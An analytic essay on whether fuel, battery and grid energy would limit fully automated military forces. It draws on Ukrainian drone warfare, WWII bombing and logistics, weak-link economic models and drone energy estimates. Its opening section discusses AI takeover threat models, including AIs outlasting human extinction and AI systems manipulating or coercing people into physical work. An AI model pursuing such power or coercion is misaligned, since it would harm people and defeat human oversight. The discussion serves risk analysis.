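# Fuel and Electric Power as a Limit on Automated Military Forces

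## The question and the three forms of energy

An automated force is an armed force whose weapons, transport and supply all work without human labour. No such force exists today. Armies have many uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, but people support all of them, and much of that work concerns energy. People refine the fuel, truck it forward, run the generators, charge the batteries and keep the power stations running. In an automated force, machines would have to do each of these jobs.

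It isn't obvious whether energy would be the hardest input for an automated force to secure. The force also needs ammunition, spare parts, computer chips, metals and some means of repair, and any of these could run short first. Energy is a serious candidate because the force needs it constantly. Shells can sit in a depot for years, but a drone, a truck or a rack of servers stops within minutes or hours of losing its supply. On the other hand, fuel keeps well in tanks, and refineries and power stations already run with few workers for the energy they produce.

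Much of the interest in the question comes from people who study whether AI systems could take power from humans. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. She means a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and repair that industry. The set counts as self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

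Her definition covers both what AI could do in principle and what people have actually handed over to it. Suppose, in her example, that AI systems could do every job in the chain, but humans still built and maintained the power plants. If the humans then died, the AIs might struggle to build enough robots in time to save the grid they run on, though she allows that they might find a creative way around this. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly argues that if people run the grid's power plants, AIs that killed everyone before AIs could run the plants would cut off their own power.

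Extinction is only one kind of takeover. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power while still depending on humans for key physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce people into doing them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when AI might become fully self-sufficient.

A military force also has less to do than a self-sufficient AI population. It only has to outlast an opponent, not copy itself forever. A force with six months of diesel in its tanks can fuel its vehicles through a three-month war, whatever happens at the refinery. A system could therefore fail Cotra's test badly and still be able to fight, so her milestone can't settle the military question by itself.

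### Refined fuel, charged batteries and grid power

Refined fuel means petrol, diesel and jet fuel made from crude oil. It moves nearly everything heavy that an army owns, including the diesel trucks that carry its supplies, among them more diesel. A pipeline or ship takes crude from the well to a refinery, where heat separates it into fractions and further units turn those fractions into usable fuels. The diesel then goes to a tank farm, and from there by pipe, rail or road to a depot near the fighting. There it is loaded into a smaller tanker, and at the end of the chain a person with a nozzle refuels the vehicles.

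Charged batteries power small equipment, especially small drones and radios. Serowik and Szulczyk (2026), in *Powering the Front*, a U.S. Army paper on electricity at the Ukrainian front line, list drones, radios, command systems, jamming equipment, precision-guided weapons and medical devices among the items that become useless without power. The U.S. Army's *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy* states that a drone launch team with no way to recharge "becomes irrelevant after its first sortie". Serowik and Szulczyk also note that fuel and ammunition have long had their own supply chains, whereas a platoon that needs electricity often has to improvise with whatever military and civilian equipment it can find.

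Charging a battery in the field requires a charger and a power source, which may be a diesel generator, a vehicle's engine, a solar panel or a wall socket. Field charging therefore often depends on the fuel supply chain or the grid. It also needs a separate supply chain for the batteries themselves. A reusable drone wears out its battery over many flights, but a one-way attack drone destroys its battery every time it works as intended, so the next drone needs a new one.

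Grid power serves fixed sites such as bases, repair workshops, arms factories and data centres. Of these, data centres matter most to an automated force, because the larger AI models that might plan its operations need far more computing power than a drone can carry. Their electricity comes from a power station, which needs its own fuel supply unless it runs on wind, sun or water. It then passes through a transformer that raises the voltage, long-distance lines, a substation that lowers the voltage, and local cables. A control centre has to keep generation matched to demand from second to second. The system is large, fixed and easy to find on a map. Serowik and Szulczyk note that Russia has deliberately struck Ukraine's national grid to disrupt civilian life and weaken morale.

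These three supplies depend on one another. The field generator burns diesel. The refinery that made the diesel needs electricity for its pumps and controls, and the crew that repairs the power line to the refinery arrives in a diesel truck. A force that has secured two of the three may still lose them all if the third fails. The dependence can also help, because a base with generators and full tanks can keep running through a grid failure for as long as the diesel lasts.

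### Watts, watt-hours and a litre of diesel

Discussions of this subject often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts. Energy is the amount that has flowed, and a convenient unit for it is the watt-hour, which is one watt sustained for one hour. A machine needs enough power to run at all, and the amount of energy available determines how long it can keep running. A kilowatt is a thousand watts and a megawatt is a million. Engineers use megawatts to describe large bases, data centres and power plants. A generator that runs at 5 kilowatts for two hours delivers 10 kilowatt-hours.

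Energy density is the amount of energy stored in each kilogram or litre of a material. Conversion losses are the energy that escapes, nearly always as heat, when a machine turns one form of energy into another. Comparing energy sources by density alone gives badly wrong results, as the example of a litre of diesel shows.

A litre of diesel holds about 10.6 kilowatt-hours of heat. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy conversion calculators* gives 137,381 British thermal units for a US gallon of diesel and 3,412 for a kilowatt-hour, which works out to 40.3 kilowatt-hours a gallon, and a US gallon is 3.785 litres. European tables tend to give about 10 kilowatt-hours a litre because they leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapour. Petrol holds about an eighth less heat than diesel by volume.

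The U.S. Army rates the MEP-802A, a small diesel generator, at 5 kilowatts. Its manual, *TM 9-6115-641-24*, lists its fuel use as 0.55 gallons (2.1 litres) an hour. If that rate applies at full output, the generator produces 2.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, about 23% of the heat in the fuel. The other 77% leaves through the exhaust and the cooling air, which makes the generator easier for a thermal camera to find.

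Larger generators turn more of their fuel's heat into electricity. *Advanced Medium Mobile Power Sources* (2019), from the manufacturer Cummins, gives full-load consumption of 2.46 gallons an hour for a 30-kilowatt army generator and 4.47 for a 60-kilowatt one. By the same arithmetic, their efficiencies are about 30% and 33%. Marine Corps Systems Command's *Generator Set, 5kW, 60Hz, AMMPS, Skid Mounted* gives an average of only 0.34 gallons an hour for a newer 5-kilowatt generator, but does not state the load. At full output that would mean an efficiency of 36%, higher than the 60-kilowatt generator's, so the average probably describes a generator working well below its rating.

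A lithium-ion battery would have to weigh about 12 kilograms to supply the 2.4 kilowatt-hours that the small generator delivers from a litre of diesel. This assumes 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a fair round number, though packs vary. A poor pack (150 watt-hours per kilogram) would weigh 16 kilograms, and a very good one (250) just under 10. The litre of diesel weighs about 0.85 kilograms, so the 12-kilogram battery is roughly fourteen times as heavy, even though the generator loses more than three quarters of the fuel's energy.

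Comparisons of fuel with batteries often use the fuel's raw heat instead. A battery that held all 10.6 kilowatt-hours would weigh 53 kilograms, and the factor would rise to more than sixty. But a radio needs electricity, so the smaller factor is more accurate for most purposes. A better generator would raise that factor, and a better battery would lower it.

For short jobs, a battery is lighter than diesel once the generator's own weight is counted. Cummins lists its 30-kilowatt set at 2,215 pounds, or about 1,005 kilograms. Running it for an hour takes about 8 kilograms of diesel, while a battery supplying the same 30 kilowatt-hours would weigh 150 kilograms. The generator and its fuel weigh more than the battery for jobs of up to roughly seven hours, and less for longer ones. For a week's supply, the battery would be far heavier. This is partly why a drone that flies for minutes carries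 a battery and a truck that drives all day carries a fuel tank.

Losses also add up at each step. If the charger and battery together lose another tenth, slightly under 2.2 of the 10.6 kilowatt-hours in a litre of diesel reach the drone's motors and electronics. A site that draws one megawatt around the clock uses 24 megawatt-hours a day. Supplying it from the 60-kilowatt sets would take 17 of them and about 6,800 litres of diesel a day, which people or machines would have to deliver.

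### How automated armies are now

Ukraine is the most relevant case because no other war has used so many drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones account for about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov was campaigning for an "Army of Robots", so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it's exactly right, it doesn't show who or what was flying the drones.

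A person does most of the flying. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) follows a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. A pilot flies it with a control stick and picks the target on a screen. Once the drone has locked on, he lets go, and the onboard computer steers for the last 500 metres. This is useful mainly because jamming the radio link can then no longer stop the attack.

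Even this partial autonomy is uncommon. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The share has presumably grown since. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame writes in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that reliable counts don't exist, but reports still suggest that such drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed.

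McAuliffe lists several exceptions. Russia's V2U drone carries a small Nvidia computer and can select and attack a target without an operator after launch. Those that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest a human controller. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets with no radio link to a pilot, though Ukraine has not mass-produced it. The technology for removing the pilot therefore exists in some form, but it is unclear whether it works well enough to replace pilots in general. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes one specialist who expects the operator to stay for at least the medium term.

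Ground vehicles are further behind in autonomy, which matters more for energy because fuel and batteries move mostly by ground. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people steered all of the machines by remote control, and that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to explore autonomous navigation on the ground.

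Better guidance reduces the energy that each strike takes. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. Fewer batteries then need charging for each target, but people still have to charge them, fuel the generator and fix whatever broke on the last flight, because the autonomy in these weapons begins after launch.

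## What it means for energy to be the binding constraint

A drone sortie uses an airframe, a charged battery, a payload and some minutes of work on the ground. A surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, so ten thousand airframes with no batteries fly no sorties. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output. While that shortage lasts, adding more of any other input doesn't increase output.

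The simplest formal version assumes that every sortie uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Write x₁ for the amount of one input that the force has each day and a₁ for the amount that a single sortie takes, and do the same for the other inputs. The number of sorties is then

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Each fraction is the number of sorties that one input would allow if the force had unlimited amounts of everything else. The smallest fraction sets the output, and its input is the binding constraint. Any of the other inputs left at the end of the day is slack. The shadow price of an input is the output gained from one more unit of it, which is 1/a for an input that binds alone and zero for an input with slack. Shadow prices have little to do with purchase prices. Fuel can be expensive and still have a shadow price of zero if the army already holds more than it can use.

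### A worked example

An imaginary fleet of reusable drones has enough airframes for 1,000 sorties a day, battery packs for 400 (counting every recharge) and energy for 5,000. Then an attack removes 95% of the energy.

| Input | Sorties allowed before the attack | Slack before | Sorties allowed after the attack | Slack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Battery packs | 400 | 0 | 400 | 150 |
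| Energy | 5,000 | 4,600 | 250 | 0 |

Before the attack, the fleet flies 400 sorties, limited by its battery packs. The attack cuts its energy supply by 95%, which makes energy the binding constraint and reduces the fleet to 250 sorties. Sorties fall by only 37.5% because most of the energy was not being used before the attack. A 92% cut would not have reduced sorties, since it would have left exactly enough energy for 400. Each further percentage point lost from the original supply removes 50 sorties.

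If a sortie takes half a kilowatt-hour, the attack raises the shadow price of a kilowatt-hour (the number of sorties one more would add) from zero to two, while the shadow price of a battery pack falls to zero. A buyer with money for one purchase should therefore have chosen packs before the attack and generators after it. Adding packs would have helped only until another limit was reached. If the fleet had tripled its packs before the attack, the number of airframes would have limited it to 1,000 sorties, with plenty of energy to spare.

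Whether energy is the binding constraint can change from day to day. The general claim that energy limits automated forces means that they would usually have so little spare energy that ordinary losses would use it up.

### When inputs can replace one another

The assumption of fixed proportions overstates how strictly any one input limits a force. Better guidance, for instance, reduces the number of drones needed for each target, so software can replace some of the batteries and the energy to charge them. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions. When it is between zero and one, some replacement is possible, but output still stops if any input runs out. When it is above one, output can continue without one of the inputs. Once inputs can partly replace one another, each has some shadow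 price, meaning that more of it would raise output, so how tightly energy binds is a matter of degree.

Allied bombing in 1943 was something like a test of this. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints the summary reports of the Survey, an American team that followed the armies into Germany to measure the bombing's effects. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt. After a raid that August, the plants' September output was 35% of its earlier level. Yet the Survey found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production.

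The Germans had drawn on stocks, redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing, and begun to disperse the industry. They also had time, because the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months. Replacing an input usually takes much longer than losing it, and a unit whose generator stops can't redesign its radios within hours.

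Whether energy is the binding constraint also depends on how broadly one defines the input. Nothing replaces energy as such, but a battery can charge from several sources, so a force that runs on batteries may lose one source without running short. A tank with a diesel engine can use far fewer sources.

### Four meanings of "hardest"

The claim that energy is the hardest link for an automated force runs together four claims, and each needs different evidence.

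One meaning of "binding constraint" is that energy is the scarcest input, so it has the highest shadow price and drones or guns sit idle for lack of it. Checking this requires comparing the force's stock of each input with the amount each sortie or mission uses, as in the table above.

Energy can also be the binding constraint in the sense that it is the first thing a force loses, even if it is normally abundant. A data centre on a strong grid has plenty of power, but without backup it shuts down almost at once if that supply stops.

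People may also mean that energy is the easiest input for an enemy to cut. That depends on how many sites supply it, how well the force defends them, how quickly it repairs them and how much slack it has. The imaginary fleet has so much slack that an enemy could destroy 90% of its energy without stopping a sortie. Without slack, damage spreads quickly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that in whole economies, too, damaging one link can do great harm when the chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

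The remaining claim is that the jobs that keep energy flowing are the hardest to automate. Daily output doesn't reveal this. Suppose the imaginary fleet also employs 20 technicians, each able to service 100 sorties a day. Labour then allows 2,000 sorties, its shadow price is zero, and the technicians look unimportant. But if all 20 leave and no machine can do their work, the fleet can't fly.

Which of these matters most depends on the scenario. In Cotra's example every human is dead, so there is no human enemy, and labour and the order in which things fail matter most. In a war between states, most of the workers are still there, and scarcity and enemy attack matter more.

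### Operate, maintain and rebuild

An energy system needs labour to operate, maintain and eventually replace its equipment. Operating a diesel generator means starting it, watching the load and filling the tank from hour to hour. Maintaining it means changing the oil and filters and replacing failed parts over months and years. Replacing the generator when it wears out requires a factory, the factory's suppliers and power for all of them. A controller that starts the generator and adjusts its output does part of the operating work, but none of the maintenance or replacement.

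Unattended running time is how long a plant or network keeps delivering energy after the last person leaves. It is set by whichever necessary supply or part runs out or fails first. A generator with three days of fuel and a filter that will clog in ten days runs for three days.

Stocks let a force last longer after its supply fails. If it holds a stock S, uses C a day and still receives P a day, the stock lasts S/(C − P) days. A force with 90 days of stored fuel lasts 90 days if production stops, and 180 if production falls to half of what it uses.

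An enemy can shorten all of these times, because bombs create as much repair work in an afternoon as wear would over decades. The Survey documented this at Leuna, the largest of the German plants that made synthetic fuel. Bombers put it out of production on 12 May 1944, and several thousand men had it partly running again in about ten days. Bombers struck again on 28 May, but the plant restarted on 3 June and reached 75% of capacity by early July. After the next raid, on 7 July, it took two days to restart. The raids continued, and Leuna averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

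Across the industry, as many as 350,000 men worked on repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the fuel plants and on building new ones underground. Automatic controls could have replaced very few of them.

### German aircraft and fuel in 1944

Germany's air force accumulated aircraft while fuel production collapsed. According to the Survey, the air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. Monthly fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944.

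Germany got all its aviation petrol from 13 synthetic plants, with a small contribution from three newer ones. Their aviation petrol output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, about 3% of the April figure, in the same month that fighter deliveries peaked. The plants' total fuel output fell by 95% between the start of the attacks and September, the same fraction as in the imaginary fleet. But that fleet had more than twelve times the energy it needed, while German oil had been scarce throughout the war, with little spare to absorb the loss.

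The limit here was fuel production rather than delivery, because the plants had made hardly any fuel. Reserves delayed the effect, but Germany used more oil than it produced from May 1944 onwards and had practically exhausted its reserves within six months. In August the air force cut the running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour and reduced pilot training further. By January 1945 the petrol shortage had virtually ended the production of all aircraft except jets.

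Bombers had also attacked the aircraft factories, with much less lasting effect. Those factories had spare capacity, their machine tools often survived when the buildings were destroyed, and the Germans could split production among many small sites. The fuel plants were too large and complex to break up easily, and the bombers came back whenever one restarted. Cutting the fuel supply was easier but still took a large effort, with 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna alone.

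The Survey had "no clear answer" on where the new fighters went. Some may have been lost on the way to their units or destroyed on the ground, others may have lacked fuel or pilots, and some may have existed only in inflated production figures. The evidence therefore doesn't show that thousands of them were grounded for lack of fuel.

The German air force had ceased to be effective by the spring of 1944, before the main attack on oil. American escort fighters had been shooting down its aircraft and killing its experienced pilots since January, so pilots were probably a tighter limit than fuel at first. The fuel shortage then made pilots harder to replace, because training uses fuel. An automated air force wouldn't need fuel to train pilots, but it would still burn fuel on every mission.

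### The Third Army's halt in France

At the end of August 1944, the American Third Army under General Patton ran short of fuel while chasing a beaten enemy across France. *The Halt at the Meuse*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, records that deliveries on 28 August fell 100,000 gallons short of the day's use, roughly what one of Patton's armoured divisions burned in a day of cross-country fighting. On 30 August the army received 31,975 gallons, 8% of the roughly 400,000 it used in a day. By the morning of 2 September, lack of fuel had brought it to a standstill.

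In this case fuel was accumulating at the beaches and ports of Normandy, and the difficulty was moving it to the front. Allied bombers had wrecked the railways west of the Seine before the invasion. A pipeline had reached Alençon, still far behind the front, but it carried little. Trucks carried most of the fuel, and a round trip from the Third Army's area took three days on average. An airlift by more than a thousand planes postponed the worst of the shortage for a couple of days. The stranded tanks needed fuel at the Meuse, and another litre in a Normandy depot was worth nothing to them, so truck space had the high shadow price.

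Ruppenthal reports in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* that by early September commanders had immobilised three divisions so that their vehicles could haul supplies. Even then, the First Army received about 3,300 tons of supplies a day and the Third about 2,500, roughly half of what they required. The ports were unloading less than the armies needed but more than the remaining trucks could clear.

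The transport shortage meant that someone had to stop. Patton's Third Army ran out of fuel sooner than the First Army because its advance was secondary to the main attack further north, and the First Army had priority for supplies.

More petrol might not have carried the armies much further either. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, also from the official history, rejects the common belief that they could have kept going with enough of it. By mid-September their tanks and trucks were badly worn after weeks without adequate maintenance, and there were almost no spare parts near the front. If enough fuel had arrived, repair would probably have been the next limit.

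The Third Army ran short because it could not move enough fuel to the front, a problem that an inventory of fuel would not have shown. Germany did not have enough aviation fuel to deliver, so more trucks would have helped little. An automated force would have to both obtain enough fuel and deliver it using only machines.

### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have built similar models to ask what happens when machines take over most of the work in an economy but not all of it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks. In its simplest form, their formula for output is

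Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below one

Here Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …), and output is limited mainly by the scarcest task, the weak link. With two tasks at levels of 400 and 5,000, for example, output is about 370. Doubling the first task raises output to about 690, while increasing the second without limit raises it only to 400.

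Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people can fully replace each other within any one task. Machines can therefore take over a human task once they are good enough at it, but until then, extra machines elsewhere can't make up for it. In one of their simulations, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

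The paper is preliminary, and it estimates past automation by querying ChatGPT, a step the paper calls "heroic". Its dates deserve little weight when applied to an army. But the mechanism applies well, because an army that can't refuel gains little from better targeting.

A related model, from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, concerns quality. It is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe but still produces an unacceptable dish. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a fuel delivery has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of deliveries arrive. At 95% per step, only about 60% do. If nine steps are perfect but a robot connects the hose correctly only half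 the time, half the deliveries fail.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. It can therefore make sense to automate several tasks together or none at all. A self-driving tanker saves little labour if it still carries a person to connect the hose, but automating both the driving and the hose removes the need for that person.

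The position of the remaining human tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow, not only on how many of them machines can do. One small crew might handle five human jobs at a single fuel depot, but the same five jobs at five points along a road would need people at each point.

In theory, some physical work might never be fully automated. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) expresses one version of this mathematically. In this model, if replacing all the human labour in an essential physical task would take more computing than will ever exist, people must go on doing part of the task. For example, if a repair job needs 100 workers, replacing each one takes 10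 units of computing, and only 800 units will ever exist, machines can replace at most 80 of them. As other inputs grow, the value of each additional unit of this scarce work rises without limit.

The proof's usefulness depends on its assumption about α, and it gives no reason to think that repairing a pump is such a task. It also concerns an economy whose output grows forever, while an army needs only enough output to win.

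Researchers disagree about how much weight weak links deserve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks they largely explain why economists forecast modest growth from AI while AI researchers expect a great deal. One reason for caution is that σ is hard to estimate and probably changes. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, uses one fixed number to represent how human and AI labour combine, but acknowledges that the real pattern is likely to be more complex and to change over time.

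Engineers can also eliminate a human job without building a robot to do it. For example, a pipeline carries fuel without tanker drivers. But it needs people to patrol it, find leaks and repair the pumps, so the force would have to automate those jobs instead.

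## How much energy drones, robots and their computers use

The imaginary fleet in the worked example used half a kilowatt-hour per sortie. A small quadcopter uses about a sixth of that on a flight, and a crewed fighter uses about eighty thousand times as much. Besides vehicles, a force's energy demand (the energy it uses in a given time) includes computing, support equipment such as radios and heaters, and the manufacture of whatever the force destroys or wears out. These parts differ so much in size that a count of drone batteries is a very poor guide to the total.

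### Energy per flight or per day

The Mavic 3E, a small camera quadcopter from the Chinese company DJI, weighs 915 grams and carries a 77 watt-hour battery. DJI says it can fly for up to 45 minutes in still air before the battery is empty, which means it draws about 100 watts on average. Hovering draws about 120 watts and drains the battery in 38 minutes.

First-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot flies through a camera on the nose, need more because they carry explosives and fly fast. Most use a battery with two parallel groups of six cells, according to Flash Army, a Ukrainian supplier. Its version holds 8,000 milliampere-hours at 21.6 volts, or 173 watt-hours. RobotShop's *iFlight Fullsend 6S 2P 22.2V 8000mAh-XT60H*, a sales page for a similar battery, lists 177.6 watt-hours. If charging loses a tenth of the energy, each flight takes close to 0.2 kilowatt-hours from a generator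 or the grid.

Some attack drones use more energy. Those that trail a fibre-optic cable to defeat jamming need larger batteries, according to *Game of drones* by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Better batteries don't necessarily save energy. Pawell Power, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims a 77% gain in efficiency at the same weight in Euromaidan Press' *Wow, send us another*. If that means 77% more stored energy, the common battery would hold about 0.31 kilowatt-hours, and the drone would use the extra energy to fly further or carry more.

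The best-known long-range one-way drone is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. The usual specifications don't list its fuel load, but they give enough information to estimate it. War & Sanctions' *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)* (2025), a page from Ukrainian military intelligence, lists a take-off weight of 200 kilograms, a warhead of up to 50 kilograms and a range of 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres. Sutton, in *Russian Geran Shahed Drones*, adds that the drone can carry a 90-kilogram warhead if it carries less fuel. The reference page *Shahed Aviation Industries Shahed 136* lists a range of 650 kilometres for the version with the heavier warhead.

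If the extra 40 kilograms of warhead replace 40 kilograms of fuel, and range is proportional to fuel, then the original fuel load F satisfies F − 40 = F × 650/R, where R is the original range. A range of 1,800 kilometres gives 63 kilograms of fuel, and 2,500 gives 54. Burning that much fuel releases roughly 700 to 800 kilowatt-hours of heat. RUSI's *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs* reports range estimates as low as 1,000 kilometres, but that range would require 114 kilograms of fuel, leaving an implausible 36 kilograms for the airframe, engine and electronics. The estimate is rough because the 650-kilometre figure comes from a weak source, though it can hardly be wrong by a factor of ten.

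The American MQ-9 Reaper is a large surveillance drone that also carries missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* gives the drone's fuel capacity as 4,000 pounds, or 602 gallons. *Predator B MQ 9 Reaper datasheet*, from its maker General Atomics, gives 3,800 pounds and a maximum surveillance flight of 27 hours. At about 39.5 kilowatt-hours a gallon, the smaller load holds some 23 megawatt-hours of heat. The datasheet also lists 11 kilowatts of electrical power. Even if the sensors, radios and computers drew all of that for 27 hours, they would use about 0.3 megawatt-hours, little more than 1% of the heat in the fuel.

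The figures for ground robots are the least reliable. Pawell Power and two robot operators told Kyiv Post that a battery of 118,000 milliampere-hours, weighing about two kilograms, powers a Ukrainian ground robot for a full day. The article doesn't give the voltage. At 22 volts, as in an ordinary drone battery, it would store 2.6 kilowatt-hours, or 1,300 watt-hours per kilogram, about five times as much as a very good pack. The company probably added up the capacity of the individual cells. In that case, at 3.7 volts per cell, the battery would hold about 0.44 kilowatt-hours, which is normal for its weight.

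That is too little for a day of hard driving. On soft ground, a loaded robot weighing 300 kilograms might face drag equal to a tenth of its weight. Driving 20 kilometres would then take 1.6 kilowatt-hours at the wheels, and perhaps 2.7 from the battery. The operators' robot may well last all day if it stands still for most of it.

The figures for other machines are rougher. Humanoid robots commonly carry batteries of around 2 kilowatt-hours that last four or five hours, so continuous work would take about 10 kilowatt-hours a day. Sea Hunter, an experimental American uncrewed ship, reportedly carries about 40 tonnes of fuel and can travel 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots. An M1 Abrams tank holds about 500 gallons of fuel, and an F-16 fighter carries about 7,000 pounds in its internal tanks.

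| Machine | Energy (kWh) | Form | Covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 0.077 | Battery | One flight, up to 45 minutes | DJI |
| Attack drone | 0.17–0.18 | Battery | One flight | Flash Army, RobotShop |
| Ground robot | 0.4–3 | Battery | One day | Kyiv Post and the estimate above |
| Humanoid robot | about 10 | Battery | One day of continuous work | Typical battery sizes |
| Long-range one-way drone | 700–800 | Fuel heat | One flight | Estimated from range and warhead weight |
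| Uncrewed ship | about 14,000 | Fuel heat | One day at 12 knots | Reported fuel load and range |
| Tank | about 20,000 | Fuel heat | One full load of fuel | Typical fuel capacity |
| Large surveillance drone | about 23,000 | Fuel heat | One flight, up to 27 hours | General Atomics |
| Crewed fighter | about 40,000 | Fuel heat | One internal fuel load, often about two hours | Typical fuel capacity |

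Engines lose most of their fuel's energy as heat, so dividing the fuel rows by three or four gives a fairer comparison with the battery figures. The gap is still enormous, mostly because of differences in weight and speed. Having a crew on board matters much less, since the Reaper has none and holds more fuel energy than a tank.

### What a drone team uses at the front

Serowik and Szulczyk's *Powering the Front*, which the U.S. Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned published in March 2026, estimates that a drone team uses 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and a frontline company uses 20 to 30. It also reports that a team's two generators burn 20 to 30 litres of petrol a day. The study discloses that AI helped to draft it, which is a good reason to check whether its numbers are consistent with one another.

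The study allows for 10 to 12 battery charges per team per day. With the Mavic's 77 watt-hour battery, that comes to 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatt-hours, well short of the study's figure of 2 to 3. Ten to twelve common attack-drone batteries hold 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatt-hours, and charging losses raise the energy needed to between 2.0 and 2.4. The study's figure is therefore about right for a team that flies attack drones but roughly three times too high for one that flies small quadcopters, unless it also includes screens, controllers and radios. A satellite terminal drawing 75 watts around the clock would alone add 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day.

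The fuel figure is much harder to reconcile with the team's stated energy needs. The small petrol generator that the study describes, Honda's EU2200i, has a 3.6-litre tank that lasts 3.2 hours at the rated output of 1,800 watts and 8.1 hours at a quarter of that. It delivers 1.6 kilowatt-hours per litre at the rated output and 1.0 at the lower one. At those rates, 20 to 30 litres would produce 20 to 48 kilowatt-hours, about 7 to 24 times what the team is supposed to need.

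Some of the gap comes from running an engine for a tiny load. Extending Honda's two figures in a straight line suggests that the generator burns about 0.2 litres an hour while producing no electricity. Two generators running around the clock would use about 10 litres a day this way, and charging the drone batteries would add only 1 to 1.5 litres. Low load can therefore explain a bit over 11 litres, leaving another 8 to 18 litres unexplained.

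By the same linear estimate, that fuel would generate 16 to 36 kilowatt-hours. Heaters, lights, radios and jammers could use that much, since a 1-kilowatt heater running all day takes 24 kilowatt-hours. But a team with such equipment uses more than 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours a day, and its fuel would generate about as much electricity as the study's figure for an entire company. The team may be sharing its generators with neighbours, or the fuel figure may describe a day of heavy use.

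The lower electricity figure seems a trustworthy estimate of what the drones themselves use, because battery capacities support it. The fuel figure measures what a vehicle or person has to carry to the position. If both are right, only about 1% of the petrol's heat becomes electricity for the team. An automated force that copied this arrangement would spend most of its delivery effort on fuel whose energy never reaches a drone.

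Figures for larger units suggest attack drones are a small part of frontline electricity demand. OSW reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. Charging all 2,500 would take only 500 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 17 a day. Although a brigade has thousands of soldiers, this is less than the study's figure for one of its companies.

Temperature can change all of these figures. Defense One's *Chilling effects* (2025) reports that the 10th Mountain Division found drone batteries ran down quickly in below-freezing weather in Germany. Each flight may use no more energy than before but cover less distance or leave less time over the target. DJI allows the Mavic to fly at −10 °C but sets a minimum of 5 °C for charging the battery, so in winter the batteries have to be warmed before charging.

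### One hundred thousand flights a day

Even a very large drone fleet can use little electricity. If a force flies 100,000 attack drones a day and each needs 0.2 kilowatt-hours, the fleet uses 20 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 0.83 megawatts.

The example is far above current use. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a Hudson Institute report by Fried, gives an estimate of 10,000 drones a day in Ukraine. Production figures suggest a similar scale, since OSW expected Ukrainian companies to build more than 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025, or about 12,000 a day.

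The fuel in one Abrams tank contains roughly 20 megawatt-hours of heat. After losses in 60-kilowatt army generators, that fuel would charge about a third of the 100,000 drones. Charging the whole fleet with the same generators would take around 5,600 litres of diesel a day, less than one large tanker truck carries.

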